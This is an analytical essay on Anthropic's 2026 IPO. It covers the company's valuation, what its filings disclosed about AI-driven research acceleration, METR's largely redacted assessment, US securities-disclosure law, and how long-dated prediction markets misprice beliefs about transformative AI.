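A company that wants to sell shares to the American public for the first time has to file a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator. Anthropic filed a confidential draft on 1 June 2026, when its private valuation was $965 billion, according to Fortune (2026). It made its filing public on 26 October (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic IPO Preview* explains that US rules require at least 15 days between the public filing and the road show, when managers present the company to large investors. Anthropic began its road show on the fifteenth day.

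The starting range was well below the $2 trillion that some people had suggested weeks earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*). Strong demand pushed the final price above the range (Krudy, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*). The later prices come from *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (EconoTimes, 2026) and *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (AiSeek, 2026). The last four valuations are the $1.5 trillion figure scaled by the share price.

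| Date | Share price | Value of the company |
|---|---|---|
| 10 November (proposed range) | $70–78 | Up to $1.4 trillion |
| 18 November (sale price) | $83.00 | $1.5 trillion |
| 19 November (first trade) | $111.50 | $2.0 trillion |
| 19 November (close) | $97.17 | $1.8 trillion |
| Low in the following week | $73.85 | $1.3 trillion |
| 30 November (close) | $106.45 | $1.9 trillion |

The sale price valued Anthropic at about 22 times a year's revenue, compared with about 7 times for Nvidia in early December. Buyers did not need to expect transformative AI to pay that price. A buyer who wanted a return of 10% a year and received no dividends for ten years would need Anthropic to be worth $3.9 trillion in 2036. At 20 times profit, which is fair for a company growing by 5% a year, Anthropic would have to earn about $195 billion that year. Nvidia was already earning $261 billion a year in late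 2026. By comparison, if the world economy grew by 30% in one year and Anthropic kept 1% of the increase as profit, it would earn $360 billion.

Anthropic's offering raised $81.3 billion, more than any before it. The previous record was the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history*. Existing shareholders sold only 24 million of the 980 million shares sold in it, Anthropic (2026) announced. This is only weak evidence that insiders didn't think the price was far too high, because banks that run such offerings usually stop insiders from selling for several months.

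Investors can buy a share of the AI developer xAI through its owner, SpaceX, which also has a rocket business. Google and Meta have been listed for years, and the smaller Chinese developers Zhipu AI and MiniMax were listed before July 2026. OpenAI filed a confidential draft for an IPO in June, when it was valued at $852 billion, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. It had not decided when to list (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*).

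### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's revenue for July to September was $17.0 billion, twelve times as much as a year earlier, but it made an operating loss of $567 million, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The company had also signed contracts for about $895 billion of future purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, which is equal to 13 years of revenue at the current rate. These contracts are better evidence of what Anthropic's managers expect than their written forecasts, because breaking the contracts would be very expensive if growth stopped.

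Anthropic reported in the October filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code in September and that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Neither figure measures how fast the models improve, because scarce computing power limits how many experiments researchers can run, as Aschenbrenner concedes.

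A threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous AI, is closer to what an investor would want to know. Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects as much progress in one year as it would otherwise make in two, and if AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the speed-up. For the same reason, this differs from doubling researchers' productivity. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared what Anthropic told investors in three successive filings:

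| Filing | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice a large acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | It had missed such an acceleration in the past, and might "imminently meet" the threshold |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build |

Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected, or when. The day before the last filing, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold by itself.

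Investors learned only eight days before the sale that Anthropic expected AI to double its rate of progress. They paid more than the proposed price range, but the filing may not have been the reason. Real bond yields also rose around that time, but the inflation news is a simpler explanation.

Huxiu's *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (2026) counted nine safety risks in Anthropic's prospectus, six of them about AI itself, including weapons development, cyberattacks, autonomous behaviour and AI that improves itself. The company also warned that its staff might lose the ability to understand and control parts of its research. These warnings are much less ordinary than those Jaworski and Sutton found in British annual reports. But in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the newsletter writer Mowshowitz complained that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger to sound like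 a normal business.

Mowshowitz also noted that self-improving AI is Anthropic's main business plan, and that the company told investors it would lose to its rivals without self-improvement. The prospectus therefore included the central step in Aschenbrenner's argument, though it was 338 pages long and many buyers presumably didn't read it. The professional investors Krudy quoted had more familiar concerns. Will Hobbs of the wealth manager Brooks Macdonald found the valuation "too rich", given doubts about competition and the size of the market. Ken Fisher, who founded Fisher Investments, said better times to buy a company's shares often come long after it lists.

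### The evidence Anthropic withheld

On 5 November, METR published an outside estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving its models. METR staff had spent eleven weeks at the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen people and studied internal data on test results, computing, staff numbers and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

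The estimate is very uncertain. On Anthropic's combined index of test results, progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models, the figure was 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised if the true speed-up was nearer 1.3 or 3. If transformative AI were 20 years away at the old pace, it would be about 15 years away at 1.3 times that pace, 10 years at twice the pace and less than 7 at three times.

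Investors could not have narrowed that range using public evidence. METR wrote in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence behind them. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. The removed material included forecasts of how Anthropic's future models would perform, and Anthropic based its announcement to investors five days later on those forecasts.

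Anthropic also expressed less certainty in the private version of its August risk report than in the public one. In public, the company said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), its central estimate in the private version was just below two, and it thought a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one measure implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic might already have crossed its threshold in July, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

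The missing evidence matters more than the difference between 1.97 and 2, which hardly affects anyone's timeline. An investor who suspects an AI company of exaggerating has little reason to trust a conclusion that no outsider can check. That investor could have read METR's finding on the day it came out, in the Associated Press story that Scripps News published as *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). The Nasdaq fell 5.5% that day over other worries, so an event study could not isolate the effect of the news.

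### What the law requires

US securities law allows companies to withhold some information that investors would like to have. A prospectus must cover the company's business, accounts, main risks and any important trends its managers know about. Investors can sue if it omits a material fact that the rules require or that is needed to keep the rest from being misleading. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

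The Supreme Court ruled in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that courts should decide whether information about an uncertain event is material by weighing the event's probability against its size. Suppose an unreleased model has a 2% chance of making its developer worth ten times as much. That chance raises the company's expected value by 18%, which investors would want to know. By this test, even weak evidence of transformative AI could be material.

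A company can still keep a material fact secret, because the Court added in the same case that silence is misleading only if the company has a duty to speak. Listed companies have to publish quarterly reports and announce certain events, such as a bankruptcy or a change of auditor, within four business days. Training a much better AI model is not one of those events. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Court ruled that investors can sue over half-truths under the main anti-fraud rule, but not over pure silence. A partial description of an unreleased model is riskier than silence, so a lawyer might advise an AI company to say nothing about it.

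Lawmakers would find it hard to write a better disclosure rule. Unlike revenue, an AI system's abilities have no agreed measure. Managers may not know those abilities themselves, as Anthropic admitted about past accelerations. Publishing the details could also help rivals copy the model, which would harm the shareholders the law is supposed to protect.

The law also affects which beliefs companies publish. Listing a danger in a prospectus helps protect a company from lawsuits if the danger later occurs, so a warning of catastrophe is weak evidence that managers expect one. An optimistic forecast can lead to a lawsuit if it proves wrong, and the legal protection listed companies have for such forecasts does not cover an initial public offering. A company that expected 30% economic growth would therefore have good reason to leave that forecast out of its prospectus.

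### Prediction markets on AI

Prediction markets could reveal beliefs that companies do not publish. Traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 30 cents suggests a probability of about 30%. Metaculus, by contrast, only averages people's forecasts, and traders on the website Manifold use play money. Halperin told Benzell and Fradkin that neither is a real prediction market, because forecasters have no financial reason to pay attention and keep their forecasts up to date.

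The best contract he knew of was on the exchange Kalshi, about whether AI would pass a demanding version of the Turing test by 2030. In this test, judges try to tell a machine from a person in conversation. AI could pass without raising economic growth. Fradkin suggested a much more relevant market, on whether growth would reach 5% or 10% in any year before some date. Halperin said he had periodically searched for such a market and never found one.

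The Information reported, apparently in late 2025, that traders on Kalshi and its rival Polymarket put the chance of OpenAI announcing AGI in the following year at 11% to 15%. On Manifold, traders thought AGI was equally likely to arrive before or after 2036. The real-money contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket depend on an announcement rather than on what AI can do. Nvidia's chief executive said in September 2026 that OpenAI had achieved AGI, but his statement presumably did not count because he does not work for OpenAI.

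Traders were much more interested in near-term events. The Information reported that they had bet nearly $10 million on OpenAI's latest model in one week. Mowshowitz noted that prediction markets also covered Anthropic before its shares traded, and implied that its value fell about 4% when its third-quarter revenue came out.

### How a long wait distorts the price

Suppose a contract will pay $1 at the end of 2035, nine years from now, if an event with a 50% chance has happened. A trader who could earn 5% a year elsewhere would pay at most

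0.50 / 1.05⁹ = $0.32

Someone who read the price as a probability would conclude that the trader thought the event had a 32% chance.

The trader would also pay only 32 cents for the opposite contract, which pays $1 if the event does not happen. But an exchange has to collect $1 for each pair of contracts, because one of them will pay out. If the exchange pays no interest and each contract costs 50 cents, only people who put the chance above 78% or below 22% would want to buy one. Everyone in between would expect to earn more by leaving the money in the bank.

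Contracts on unlikely events also stay overpriced when they take years to pay out. A dollar paid in nine years is worth 64 cents today at 5% interest, so even someone certain that the event won't happen would pay no more than 64 cents for the contract against it. The contract on the event would therefore cost at least 36 cents, even if everyone thought the event was almost impossible. Halperin described the same problem with hopeless presidential candidates, over four years instead of nine.

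An exchange could fix most of this by paying interest on traders' deposits. If it paid 4%, the trader in the example would pay about 46 cents. Contracts on transformative AI would still have another problem, because a winning bet might pay out when money is less useful. Suppose the exchange pays full interest, and a dollar will be worth only a quarter as much to the trader after an AI boom. A trader who buys a contract on the boom for 20 cents gains 80 cents if it happens, which is worth only 20 cents to the trader, and loses 20 cents if it doesn't. If the boom has a 50% chance, the trader just breaks even, so the market price would be 20 cents.

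### Betting on confidential release dates

Employees of AI companies know more about release dates than anyone else, and they can bet on them without buying their employer's shares. If a contract that pays $1 if a model is released this month costs 30 cents, an employee who knows the release is certain can turn $3,000 into $10,000 within weeks. The Information reported that companies were scrambling to stop employees from using confidential information to place such bets. The report suggests that the companies considered this a real risk, but it doesn't show how many employees had done it.

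Such bets would make prices more accurate, much as informed buying may have raised Lithium Corporation's share price before the hydrogen bomb test. They would also leak company secrets and take money from less informed traders, who might then leave the market. So far the leaks look modest, since the market on GPT-5's release date began to move only four days before the release. Employees with private reasons to expect transformative AI by 2035 have much less incentive to bet, because they would wait years for the money and be much less certain of winning.
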